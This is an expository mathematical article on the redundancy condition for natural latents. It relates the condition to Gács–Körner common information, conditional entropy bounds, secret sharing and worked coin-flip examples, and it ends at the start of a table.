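# The redundancy condition for natural latents and measures of redundant information

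## Natural latents and the two conditions that define them

A natural latent is a hidden variable that captures what several observed variables have in common. John Wentworth and David Lorell define it by two conditions in *Natural Latents* (2025). The mediation condition requires the observed variables to be independent of one another given the hidden variable. The redundancy condition requires each observed variable to be enough, on its own, to determine the hidden variable's value. The redundancy condition is closely related to ideas in information theory, notably partial information decomposition, which tries to measure how much information several sources share about a target.

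The standard physical example is a sealed container of gas at thermal equilibrium, with an unknown temperature. The observables are two random variables, X₁ and X₂, which give the positions and velocities of the molecules in two small chunks of the gas. The chunks are some distance apart, and each holds a great many molecules. The temperature satisfies redundancy because an observer could compute it very precisely from either chunk alone and get almost exactly the same answer. It also satisfies mediation because chaotic motion wipes out any finer trace that one chunk leaves on the other, so an observer who already knows the temperature learns practically nothing about the second chunk by studying the first. Both conditions hold only approximately, and mediation fails for chunks that are very close together, because their molecules interact directly.

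The temperature here is a latent, written Λ, which is a variable that nobody observes directly. A latent is defined by a rule that gives a probability distribution over its values for each possible state of the observables. For the temperature, the rule maps the motions of the molecules to a narrow range of values. Two people can therefore agree completely about the gas and still describe it with different latents.

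### Five quantities measured in bits

Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. The five quantities involved have standard definitions, which *Simulating Noisy Channel Interaction* (2014), a paper in theoretical computer science, lists with logarithms in base 2. One example illustrates most of them. In it, X is the result of a fair coin toss, and Y is a clerk's record of that result, which is wrong one time in ten.

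*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to encode a variable: H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Whatever the clerk writes, the coin matches it with probability 0.9, so H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits. If the clerk never made mistakes, H(X|Y) would be zero. Zero conditional entropy means that Y determines X.

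*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For the coin and the record, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is symmetric and equals zero exactly when the variables are independent.

*Conditional mutual information*, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Suppose two clerks watch the same coin toss, X, and make their errors independently. Their records, Y₁ and Y₂, disagree 18% of the time and have a mutual information of 0.320 bits. For someone who saw the coin, one record adds nothing about the other, so I(Y₁;Y₂|X) = 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two separate fair coins have no mutual information, but for someone who knows whether they match, either coin reveals the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

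*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.531 bits. Swapping them gives 0.737 bits, so the order matters. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) notes that KL divergence is not a true distance and can be infinite. It is infinite when Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows.

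The figure of 0.531 bits appears twice because mutual information is the average KL divergence between an observer's beliefs about X after reading the record (90 to 10) and before reading it (50 to 50).

### Mediation

A latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁, …, Xₙ if, for every value of Λ, their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ)

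The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that this factorisation would give:

D( P(Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) … P(Xₙ|Λ) )

With two observables, the factor P(Λ) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ). The error is then the number of bits that the observables still share after conditioning on Λ.

In the two-clerk example, the observables are the clerks' records. If Λ is the coin, the error is zero. With nothing to condition on, the error is the full 0.320 bits. If Λ is the record of a third, equally error-prone clerk, the error is 0.091 bits, because the third record accounts for most but not all of the agreement between the other two.

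Mediation does not limit how much information a latent can contain. In the gas, the temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll mediates just as well as the temperature alone. The complete state of the first chunk, X₁, also mediates, because once X₁ is known, X₂ provides no further information about it.

### Redundancy

Redundancy supplies the missing limit. In the form that Wentworth and Lorell give it, a latent Λ satisfies the redundancy condition over X₁, …, Xₙ if there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

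Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

The paper calls a latent that meets this condition a "redund". Each function takes only its own observable as input, so it is not enough for the observables to determine Λ jointly. The functions may differ between observables, but they must all return the same value. In one of the paper's illustrations, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and the bicycle's colour is a redund to the extent that a viewer can tell it from any one patch.

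If the two clerks never err, the coin is a redund over their records, and each function simply returns the recorded result. At an error rate of one in ten, no function of a single record always returns the true result, so the exact condition fails. An approximate condition, H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, covers such cases by allowing some remaining uncertainty.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, but a variable can be one without being the other. An observer can tell from either chunk of gas whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, unless the temperature is very close to 50 °C, so this single bit is a redund. It holds too little information to be a mediator, because two chunks that are both known to be hotter than 50 °C still have their exact temperature in common and so are not independent. The complete state of the first chunk is a mediator, but it holds too much information to be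 a redund, because nobody can reconstruct it from the second chunk. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on the paper, describes a mediator as containing essentially all of the information that the observables have in common, and a redund as containing essentially nothing else.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), an earlier essay, has an example that needs no approximation. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies only the green lines onto a second sheet and sends that copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures. Each picture contains all of them, and once they are known, neither picture gives any further information about the other.

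Many sets of observables have no natural latent. The same essay considers three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The tosses are independent given the bias, but a single toss is far too little to reveal it. No other latent works either, because one that can be recovered from the first toss can carry only about one bit. It would have to be essentially the first toss itself, which the other tosses do not determine. With 1,000 tosses in two batches of 500, either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent over the two batches. Whether a natural latent exists thus depends on how one divides the data into observables.

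### What the conditions are for

Wentworth and Lorell want the two conditions because they guarantee translation between agents' latents. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their models may contain different latents, each required only to mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. Naturality is sufficient by a theorem that any mediator determines any redund. It is also necessary because X₁ and X₂ are each trivially mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

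The agents could be a human and an AI system, people from different cultures, or supporters of an old scientific theory and of its successor. In each case, agreement about predictions does not by itself ensure any agreement about internal concepts, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If mediation and redundancy hold with small errors, their guarantee still applies in the sense that Alice's latent has low entropy given Bob's. The guarantee does not extend to agents who agree only approximately about the observables, a limitation that came up in the comments on the LessWrong posting of *Natural Latents*.

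### How the redundancy condition took its present form

The idea began as a claim about abstraction. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth argued that a good abstraction is information available in many different places. For example, an observer could estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the metal. To isolate such information, he proposed a resampling procedure that discards the value of one variable, draws a new value from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. The information that survives is redundant. If the variables are a coin toss and a perfect written record of it, each can always be recovered from the other, so the result survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred rounds erase almost everything about the original toss. At this stage, redundancy meant surviving the resampling process,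 and there was no separate condition for a latent to satisfy.

The redundancy condition first appeared in 2023, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, under the name "insensitivity". For two observables, it required both to give the same information about the latent. For more than two, it required only that an observer could ignore any one of them without losing information about the latent. The strongest variant, which requires that the latent be recoverable from any single observable, came up in the discussion under that post, with the advantage of much smaller approximation errors. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, published in March 2024, used the name "redundancy condition" and adopted the stronger requirement because it made the arguments more intuitive, though it still described the weaker one as mathematically cleaner. Four months later, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* used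 conditional entropy to measure the failure of recovery, which shortened the proofs.

The word "redund" has different meanings in two versions of the 2025 paper. In the March 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell applied it to the weaker condition, so the bicycle's colour counted as a redund because a viewer could still tell it with any one pixel hidden. That version also allowed the latent to contain random noise. This weakened the guarantee, since Alice's latent was only a noisy function of Bob's, and required an extra assumption that the two latents were independent given the observables. The September 2025 version instead defined a redund by the condition Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) and dropped the extra assumption.

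"Redundancy" also has an older meaning in coding theory, where it refers to the fraction of a message's length that a better code could save. Shannon (1948) already considered such savings in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of the field. A message can be redundant in this sense even when its parts share no information. Suppose someone records independent tosses of a coin that is known to land heads 90% of the time, using one binary digit per toss. An ideal code would need only 0.469 bits per toss, so about 53% of the message is redundant in the coding sense. Yet no toss gives any information about any other, so the tosses have nothing in common for a redund to capture.

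## Exact recovery from a single observable

If a latent Λ satisfies the redundancy condition exactly over two observables, then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ, so they also equal each other:

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

This equation relates the observables directly, without Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call it a deterministic constraint between X₁ and X₂. For example, if a dealer always hands out two cards of the same colour, no deal pairs a red card with a black one. Any exact redund with more than one value excludes some combinations of X₁ and X₂ in this way. Two functions that always return the same constant also satisfy the equation, but they exclude no combinations.

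### The graph of possible pairs

When each observable has finitely many values, a graph identifies every exact redund. Wentworth and Lorell use it in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a 2025 post mainly about approximate redunds. The graph has one vertex for each possible value of X₁ and one for each possible value of X₂. An edge joins x₁ to x₂ whenever the two values can occur together, that is, whenever P(x₁, x₂) is positive. The graph is therefore bipartite. It has one or more connected components. A path of edges links any two vertices in the same component, and no edge joins different components.

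Every exact redund is constant on each component. Each edge joins values x₁ and x₂ that occur together with positive probability, so the constraint requires f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂). If x₂ also shares an edge with x₁′, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = f₁(x₁′). Repeating this step along paths gives the same value at every vertex in the component. The component therefore determines the redund.

The component label C is itself a redund. An observer who sees only X₁ can look up which component contains its value, and so can an observer who sees only X₂. They always get the same answer, because any two values that occur together have an edge between them. Every other exact redund is a function of C, so C is the most informative one.

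All the other redunds come from merging components. With three components, there are five different redunds, not counting renamings. One is the full label, three each merge a different pair and keep the remaining component separate, and one is a constant that merges all three.

A commenter on the bounty post suggested another way to build the largest redund: combine all redunds into a single list. Each entry is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, so the whole list is too. In the exact case, this gives the same variable as the component label. Neither construction extends easily to approximate redunds, and whether a largest approximate redund exists is a separate problem.

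### The common part

Information theorists call the component label the common part of X₁ and X₂. Its entropy, H(C), is the Gács–Körner common information (Péter Gács and János Körner, *Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973).

Gács and Körner started from a different problem. In a long series of independent draws of the pair (X₁, X₂), one person sees only the X₁ values and another sees only the X₂ values. Without communicating, each computes a string of bits, and the two strings must match with a probability that approaches 1 as the series gets longer. The common information is the largest number of bits per draw that they can obtain.

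The answer is exactly H(C). Each person can do no better than read off the component label for every draw, even if they process many draws together or accept a small and shrinking chance of a mismatch.

*Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) traces the underlying idea to at least four independent early works, including a short note that Shannon wrote two decades before Gács and Körner. Another is Robert Aumann's work in game theory on common knowledge, which is what two people both know, both know that they both know, and so on.

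One of Banerjee and Griffith's examples shows that a variable may not be a redund even if both people know its value on a particular occasion. The world has four possible states. Alice cannot tell state 1 from state 4, and Bob cannot tell state 1 from state 2. If the true state is 2, Alice and Bob both know that the state is either 1 or 2. But if the true state were 1, Alice would not know this, because for her it could also be 4. A variable that records whether the state is 1 or 2 is therefore not a function of what Alice sees, so it is not a redund. States 1, 2 and 4 belong to one component because Bob cannot tell 1 from 2 and Alice cannot tell 1 from 4. The common part therefore records only whether the state is 3.

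The common part also divides the mutual information into two pieces:

I(X₁;X₂) = H(C) + I(X₁;X₂|C)

This holds because C is a function of each observable. An observer of X₁ therefore learns nothing new about C from X₂, and the H(C) bits are part of the mutual information between the two observables. The remaining term is the dependence left within the components. It cannot be negative, so the entropy of an exact redund cannot exceed the mutual information.

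An exact natural latent exists when the remaining term is zero, because the common part is then a mediator as well as a redund. Conversely, any exact natural latent is the common part up to relabeling. It is a function of C because it is a redund, and it determines C because it is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell describe the requirement as independence given the value of a deterministic constraint. Banerjee and Griffith had already stated an equivalent condition, which they called "saturable", in their 2015 survey of common information.

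### A two-block table

The following example has a one-bit common part. A fair coin picks one of two blocks, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, uniform draws from the chosen block. The joint probabilities are:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

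The graph has two components, one for each block. An observer can tell the block from either observable, since a value of 1 or 2 means the low block and a value of 3 or 4 means the high block. The block label is thus a redund with an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is also 1 bit, because each observable has an entropy of 2 bits and learning the other narrows its possible values from four to two. The observables share no further information once the block is known, so the label is a natural latent.

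The sizes of the nonzero probabilities affect mediation but not redundancy. Suppose matching values are more likely within each block, with probability 3/16 in each diagonal cell and 1/16 in each of the other possible cells. The same pairs are possible as before, so the graph is unchanged and the block label is still the most informative redund. But the mutual information rises to 1.189 bits. The extra 0.189 bits come from dependence within the blocks, which the label does not account for. The label is therefore no longer a mediator, and no exact natural latent exists.

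Suppose we change the original table by putting a small probability δ on the cell where X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3 and scaling the other probabilities by 1 − δ. This adds one edge to the graph, which joins the two blocks into one component. Any exact redund must then be constant, for any positive δ.

With δ = 0.001, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.992 bits, while the common information falls from 1 bit to zero. The title of Gács and Körner's paper, "Common information is far less than mutual information", refers to this kind of gap.

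A rare exception has such a large effect because their setting involves long sequences of draws. Suppose that two people each read the block label from their own observable, treating 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, and that they disagree on one draw in a thousand. The probability that their full strings of labels match is about 37% over 1,000 draws and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 draws. Processing the draws in a cleverer way doesn't solve the problem. Banerjee and Griffith cite a result of Witsenhausen that, when the graph is connected, two people who cannot communicate cannot extract even a single common bit.

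### Why zero probabilities matter

In their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell called probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents. They added that a distribution with no zeros can have an exact natural latent only when the observables are all independent, in which case a constant can serve as the latent.

A commenter on that post found this puzzling because independent variables satisfy the conditions without any zeros, and it seemed easy to remove the zeros from other examples by adding noise to every variable. The reply, which included a short proof, was that complete independence is the only exception.

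Under the exact redundancy condition, each observable alone gives as much information about Λ as both do together. For every pair of values that can occur, this means that

P(Λ|x₁) = P(Λ|x₁, x₂) = P(Λ|x₂).

If every pair can occur, x₁ can run through all its values while x₂ stays fixed. The right-hand side stays the same, so P(Λ|x₁) must be the same for every x₁. The observables therefore give no information about Λ. If Λ is also a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and since Λ is independent of the pair, they are also independent without conditioning on it. The argument does not assume that Λ is a function of the observables, so it also covers latents that contain random noise.

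Adding noise to every variable therefore removes the zero probabilities and the informative exact redunds that depend on them. With the two error-prone clerks, for example, all four combinations of records are possible, so the graph is connected and the records have no common part. If the errors were rarer, the mutual information would be closer to 1 bit, but the common information would still be zero.

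The same reply uses a gas as an example. If one chunk implies a temperature of 10 °C, exact redundancy requires that the other chunk never imply 20 °C, while approximate redundancy requires only that the probability of such a mismatch be close to zero. Real measurements nearly always leave some chance of a mismatch, so the bounty post describes the exact conditions as too restrictive to have much practical relevance.

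A distribution can have many zeros and still have no informative redund. For example, suppose X₁ is chosen uniformly at random from eight positions around a ring, and X₂ is either the same position or the next one clockwise, with equal probability. Of the 64 pairs, 48 are impossible, and the observables have 2 bits of mutual information. But the graph is a single loop, in which position 1 of X₁ connects to position 2 of X₂, which connects to position 2 of X₁, which connects to position 3 of X₂, and so on around the ring. No label can change along the loop, so the common information is zero.

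The zeros matter only if they separate the table into blocks once the rows and columns are suitably ordered. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of Gács and Körner's result that two people can extract common information only if the table of joint probabilities is a block matrix. The ring's table is not, because however the positions are split into groups, some possible pair crosses between groups.

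### More than two observables

The same method works for n observables. The graph has a vertex for each value of each observable, and an edge joins any two values that can occur together. The component label is again the most informative variable that an observer can recover from any one observable.

Adding an observable cannot increase the common information, as Banerjee and Griffith note, because the latent must also be recoverable from the new observable. In the two-block table, suppose X₃ is the result of a separate fair coin toss. Either result can occur with either block, so the new vertices connect the two blocks and the common part disappears. The common information is at most the smallest mutual information between any two observables, so it is zero if any two are independent, however much the others share.

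Strong redundancy requires that the latent be recoverable from each observable alone. Weak redundancy requires only that it be recoverable from the remaining observables when any one is left out. With two observables, the conditions are the same because leaving one out leaves a single observable. With three or more, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy, but not the reverse.

A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that you can't learn a statistical generalisation, such as a difference in average niceness between men and women, by meeting one man and one woman, and asked whether the redundancy condition therefore allowed only universal generalisations. The reply was that the post's weak condition allows statistical ones. Removing any one person from a large sample leaves the two averages roughly the same. The strong condition would require each person to reveal the latent, which comes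 close to requiring a universal generalisation.

### An example from secret sharing

Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, separates the two conditions completely. Let s be a secret number from 0 to 4, and let r be a random number from 0 to 4. Both are uniform and independent. Three people each receive one share, calculated modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 5:

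Xᵢ = s + i·r (mod 5), for i = 1, 2, 3.

If s = 3 and r = 4, for instance, the shares are X₁ = 2, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0.

Any two shares reveal the secret. Someone who holds X₁ and X₂ can find r, since X₂ − X₁ = r. In the example this gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5. Subtracting r from X₁ then gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5, the correct secret. The holder of X₂ and X₃ can find r in the same way. For X₁ and X₃, the difference is 2r, which also determines r because each value of 2r modulo 5 corresponds to exactly one value of r.

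A single share gives no information about the secret. If X₁ = 2, the secret could be any number from 0 to 4, because each value of s has exactly one r that gives a share of 2. These five pairs (s, r) are equally likely, so the secret is still uniformly distributed. The same is true of X₂ and X₃.

The secret therefore satisfies weak redundancy with zero error. Its strong redundancy error is H(s|Xᵢ) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the largest possible because it equals the secret's entire entropy.

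The two conditions also lead to opposite conclusions about how much the shares have in common. All 25 combinations of X₁ and X₂ are possible, so the graph is connected and only constants satisfy strong redundancy. Under weak redundancy, the relevant observables are the three pairs of shares. Each pair determines s and r, and therefore the third share. The most informative weak redund therefore contains all the information in the shares, and its entropy is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits.

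Whether a natural latent exists also depends on whether the redundancy condition is weak or strong. The combination of s and r is trivially a mediator, since it determines all three shares and so makes them conditionally independent. Under weak redundancy, it is an exact natural latent. Under strong redundancy, a natural latent would have to be a constant, which mediates only if the shares are independent. The shares are pairwise independent but not jointly independent, because any two determine the third, so no exact natural latent exists.

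Many conditions lie between strong and weak redundancy, such as recovery from any two of five observables. The redundancy lattice, a structure from partial information decomposition, orders them. Regrouping the observables can also turn one condition into another. Suppose a fourth person receives X₄ = s + 4r (mod 5). If we combine X₁ and X₂ into one observable and X₃ and X₄ into another, each reveals the secret, so the secret satisfies strong redundancy over the two. This is impossible with only three shares, because any division into two groups leaves one group with a single share.

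## Measuring approximate recovery in bits

One extra possible cell in the two-block table, however improbable, leaves only constants as exact redunds. The approximate condition replaces this all-or-nothing test with a number of bits:

H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

The redundancy error is the smallest ε for which the approximate redundancy condition holds. It equals the largest of the conditional entropies H(Λ|X₁), …, H(Λ|Xₙ), so it is determined by the observable that leaves the most uncertainty about Λ. When the error is zero, the exact condition holds.

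Suppose the extra cell of the two-block table, where X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3, has a probability of δ = 0.01, and let Λ be the block that contains X₁. Then H(Λ|X₁) = 0. An observer who sees X₂ = 1, 2 or 4 also knows Λ for certain, and only X₂ = 3 leaves any doubt. That value occurs with probability 0.2575, and on 0.01/0.2575 = 3.9% of those occasions X₁ is in the low block. A choice between two values with probabilities of 3.9% and 96.1% has an entropy of 0.237 bits, so

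H(Λ|X₂) = 0.2575 × 0.237 ≈ 0.061 bits.

In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell interpret this quantity as the average number of bits needed to specify the latent for someone who already knows the observable. A fraction of a bit is easier to understand as an average over many draws. Someone who guesses the block for each of 1,000 draws from its X₂ value will get about ten wrong. A message of about 61 bits is enough to correct the guesses, because it only has to identify those ten errors among the roughly 257 draws in which X₂ = 3.

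Because ε is an average, it can be small even when rare observations leave serious doubt. However, the probability that an observation leaves 1 bit of doubt or more is at most ε.

### Why the KL error equals the conditional entropy

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as diagrams in which arrows point from each variable to those that depend on it. For two observables, the mediation condition is X₁ ← Λ → X₂. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product of factors that the diagram represents.

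Redundancy has a diagram of the same kind, in which the latent appears twice: Λ ← Xᵢ → Λ. It requires the two copies of Λ to be independent given Xᵢ. If Xᵢ left any doubt about Λ, seeing one copy would reveal the other, so the copies can be independent only when Xᵢ determines Λ.

Let λ and λ′ be the values of the two copies, which are always equal. The error of the diagram is

Σ P(x, λ, λ′) log₂ [ P(x, λ, λ′) / ( P(x) P(λ|x) P(λ′|x) ) ].

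Every term with λ ≠ λ′ has probability zero and drops out. In the remaining terms λ′ = λ, so P(x, λ, λ′) is just P(x, λ), and the sum becomes

Σ P(x, λ) log₂ [ P(x, λ) / ( P(x) P(λ|x)² ) ].

Since P(x, λ) = P(x) P(λ|x), the numerator cancels P(x) and one of the two factors P(λ|x). This leaves

Σ P(x, λ) log₂ [ 1 / P(λ|x) ] = H(Λ|Xᵢ).

The example of the clerk who errs one time in ten allows a numerical check. Let Λ be the coin, and suppose the record shows heads. Under the diagram, the two copies are independent draws with a 90% chance of heads, so the probabilities are 0.81 for two heads, 0.01 for two tails and 0.18 for a mismatch. The copies actually always match, with probabilities of 0.9 for two heads and 0.1 for two tails. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.81) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.01) = 0.469 bits, which is the conditional entropy of the coin given the record.

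Both conditions now have errors of the same kind, so we can add them in a proof. Wentworth and Lorell do this with their Dangly Bit Lemma. If H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε, then attaching a copy of Λ to Xᵢ raises the error of any diagram containing Xᵢ by at most ε. The increase equals the mutual information between the new copy and the rest of the diagram given Xᵢ, which cannot exceed H(Λ|Xᵢ).

Two uses of the lemma prove the approximate version of the theorem that any mediator determines any redund. Let M be a mediator and Λ an approximate redund. The proof starts from X₁ ← M → X₂ and attaches one copy of Λ to X₁ and another to X₂. Dropping the observables then leaves Λ ← M → Λ, and dropping variables never increases a KL divergence. The result is

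H(Λ|M) ≤ mediation error of M + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂).

### How often the best guess is wrong

An observer who must name the value of Λ does best to choose the value that is most probable given Xᵢ. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that this guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits:

P(wrong guess) ≤ ½ H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε/2.

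Alfréd Rényi had shown the same bound for two possible values, but without the factor of one half. The proof of the sharper bound starts with this case. If an observation leaves the two values with probabilities p and 1 − p, the best guess fails with the smaller of these probabilities. Half the entropy equals the failure probability when p is 0, ½ or 1. Between those points the entropy curve is concave and the failure probability follows straight lines, so half the entropy is never less than the failure probability. Averaging over all observations gives the bound for two values.

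For more than two values, Hellman and Raviv split the guess into steps. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The observer first guesses that the value is one of the top two, which fails with probability 0.1, and then picks the more probable of the two, which adds a failure probability of 0.2. The two-value bound applies to each step, and the entropies of the steps add up to the entropy of the whole distribution, 1.157 bits. The total failure probability is 0.3, which is below half of that entropy, about 0.579.

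No multiple of the conditional entropy smaller than one half bounds the error probability of the best guess in general. If an observable reveals the latent 94% of the time and otherwise leaves two values equally likely, the conditional entropy is 0.06 bits and the best guess is wrong with probability 0.03, exactly half of that number.

The bound becomes useless when the conditional entropy H reaches 2 bits, because it then allows the guess to be wrong every time. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists a second bound, 1 − 2^(−H), in its survey of such results. The two bounds agree at 1 bit, and the second is stronger above that. At 2 bits it gives 75%, the failure rate of a guess among four equally likely values.

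*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open, in a footnote, whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of the observable equals the latent with high probability. These results show that it does, and that the best guess of the latent is such a function. With two observables, each best guess differs from Λ with probability at most ε/2, so the two guesses agree with probability at least 1 − ε. For an approximate redund, the deterministic constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) therefore holds approximately.

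The converse holds only with a qualification. Fano's inequality limits the conditional entropy when a guess from Xᵢ is wrong with probability q and Λ has k possible values:

H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ h(q) + q log₂(k − 1),

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. Specifying that variable takes at most h(q) bits on average. If the guess was right, nothing remains to specify. If it was wrong, which happens with probability q, the latent has one of the k − 1 other values, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits.

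### A corrupted ten-bit copy

The factor log₂(k − 1) matters when the latent has many possible values. Let X₁ be a string of ten random bits, which has 1,024 equally likely values. Let X₂ be a copy of X₁, except that with probability 0.001 it is instead one of the other 1,023 strings, chosen uniformly. Every pair of strings is possible, so only constants are exact redunds.

Now let Λ = X₁. The best guess from X₂ is X₂ itself, which is wrong one time in a thousand. The redundancy error is

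H(X₁|X₂) = h(0.001) + 0.001 × log₂ 1,023 = 0.0114 + 0.0100 ≈ 0.021 bits.

This is the largest error that Fano's inequality allows at that failure rate, because a corrupted copy gives no information about which of the other strings was the original. Hellman and Raviv's bound would allow a failure rate of 1.07%, about ten times the true one. X₁ is also trivially a mediator between X₁ and X₂, so X₁, which has 10 bits of entropy, is a natural latent to within 0.021 bits, although no variable satisfies the exact conditions.

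If the string had 10,000 bits instead of ten, with the same chance of corruption, the guess would still be wrong only one time in a thousand. But the redundancy error would rise to about 10 bits, because each failure would leave nearly 10,000 bits to recover. For a latent with infinitely many values, Fano's inequality puts no limit on this error. The entropy condition is therefore stricter than requiring that guesses usually succeed, and the difference grows with the number of possible values.

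Whether ε is small depends on the latent's entropy. An ε of 10 bits may be small for a latent with 10,000 bits of entropy, but 0.5 bits would be large for a latent with only 1 bit. A latent whose entropy is below ε satisfies the redundancy condition trivially.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error in a case with real statistical noise. Carol has a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is unknown, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and these two batches are the observables X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the median of the first batch, which is the majority result if heads are recorded as 1 and tails as 0.

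The first batch determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0. The second batch usually has the same majority, but it may not if the coin is nearly fair. Only the number of heads in each batch matters, which ranges from 0 to 1,000, so a short program can go through all 1,001² combinations. For each possible count in the second batch, the program finds the probability that the first batch had a majority of heads and computes the corresponding entropy. Averaging these entropies gives H(Λ|X₂) = 0.058 bits.

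Wentworth and Lorell also give a rough estimate as a sanity check. After 1,000 flips, the uncertainty about the bias is of order 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves much doubt about the first batch's median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of ½. This range covers about 0.06 of the interval from 0 to 1, so its prior probability is about 6%. The median has an entropy of about 1 bit within this range, where it is close to a fair toss, and is nearly certain elsewhere, so the average entropy is about 0.06 bits.

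The close agreement is partly luck, because two inaccuracies nearly cancel. Most of the range contributes somewhat less than 1 bit, and biases just outside it contribute more than zero. A more careful approximation assumes that the difference between the two batches' proportions of heads follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.022 for biases near ½. Adding up the entropy across all biases then gives 0.058 bits again.

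The figure of 0.058 bits alone implies that the best guess fails at least 0.7% of the time, by Fano's inequality, and at most 2.9% of the time, by Hellman and Raviv's bound. The same bell-curve approximation puts the failure rate at about 1.8%, which is how often the two medians disagree.

The example also tests the theorem about mediators and redunds. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the batches and, by the theorem, must approximately determine the median. Counting the worse redundancy error twice bounds the entropy of the median given the bias at 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first is zero. The actual entropy is about 0.041 bits.

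### Rounding a real-valued latent

The median has only two values. The bias itself can be any real number between 0 and 1, and specifying it exactly would take infinitely many digits. An appendix to *Information content in Gaussian noise* shows what happens when one rounds a real-valued variable to steps of width Δ. For small steps,

H(rounded Λ) ≈ h(Λ) − log₂ Δ.

The term h(Λ) is the differential entropy, the analogue of entropy for a variable with a continuous probability density. It does not depend on Δ, but −log₂ Δ grows by 1 bit each time Δ is halved, so the entropy of the rounded variable goes to infinity as Δ shrinks to zero.

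Feutrill and Roughan (2021), in *NPD Entropy*, use this relation in the other direction. They bin continuous data, estimate the ordinary entropy of the binned data and then correct for the bin width to obtain a differential entropy. They note that differential entropy can be negative and falls to minus infinity for a variable with no uncertainty. It would therefore be a poor measure of redundancy error, because zero would no longer indicate exact recovery.

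The same relation applies after an observation, so H(rounded Λ|Xᵢ) is about h(Λ|Xᵢ) − log₂ Δ if the steps are narrow compared with the remaining uncertainty. This grows without limit as Δ shrinks. The unrounded bias therefore has an infinite redundancy error even after a million flips, although an observer could estimate it very accurately. The claim about the bias of a die in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore needs the phrase "to reasonable precision".

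The following table shows the effect for Carol's coin. Λ is the interval that contains the true bias when the range from 0 to 1 is split into equal intervals. The errors are approximate and the same for either batch of 1,000 flips.

| Width of interval | Entropy of Λ | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
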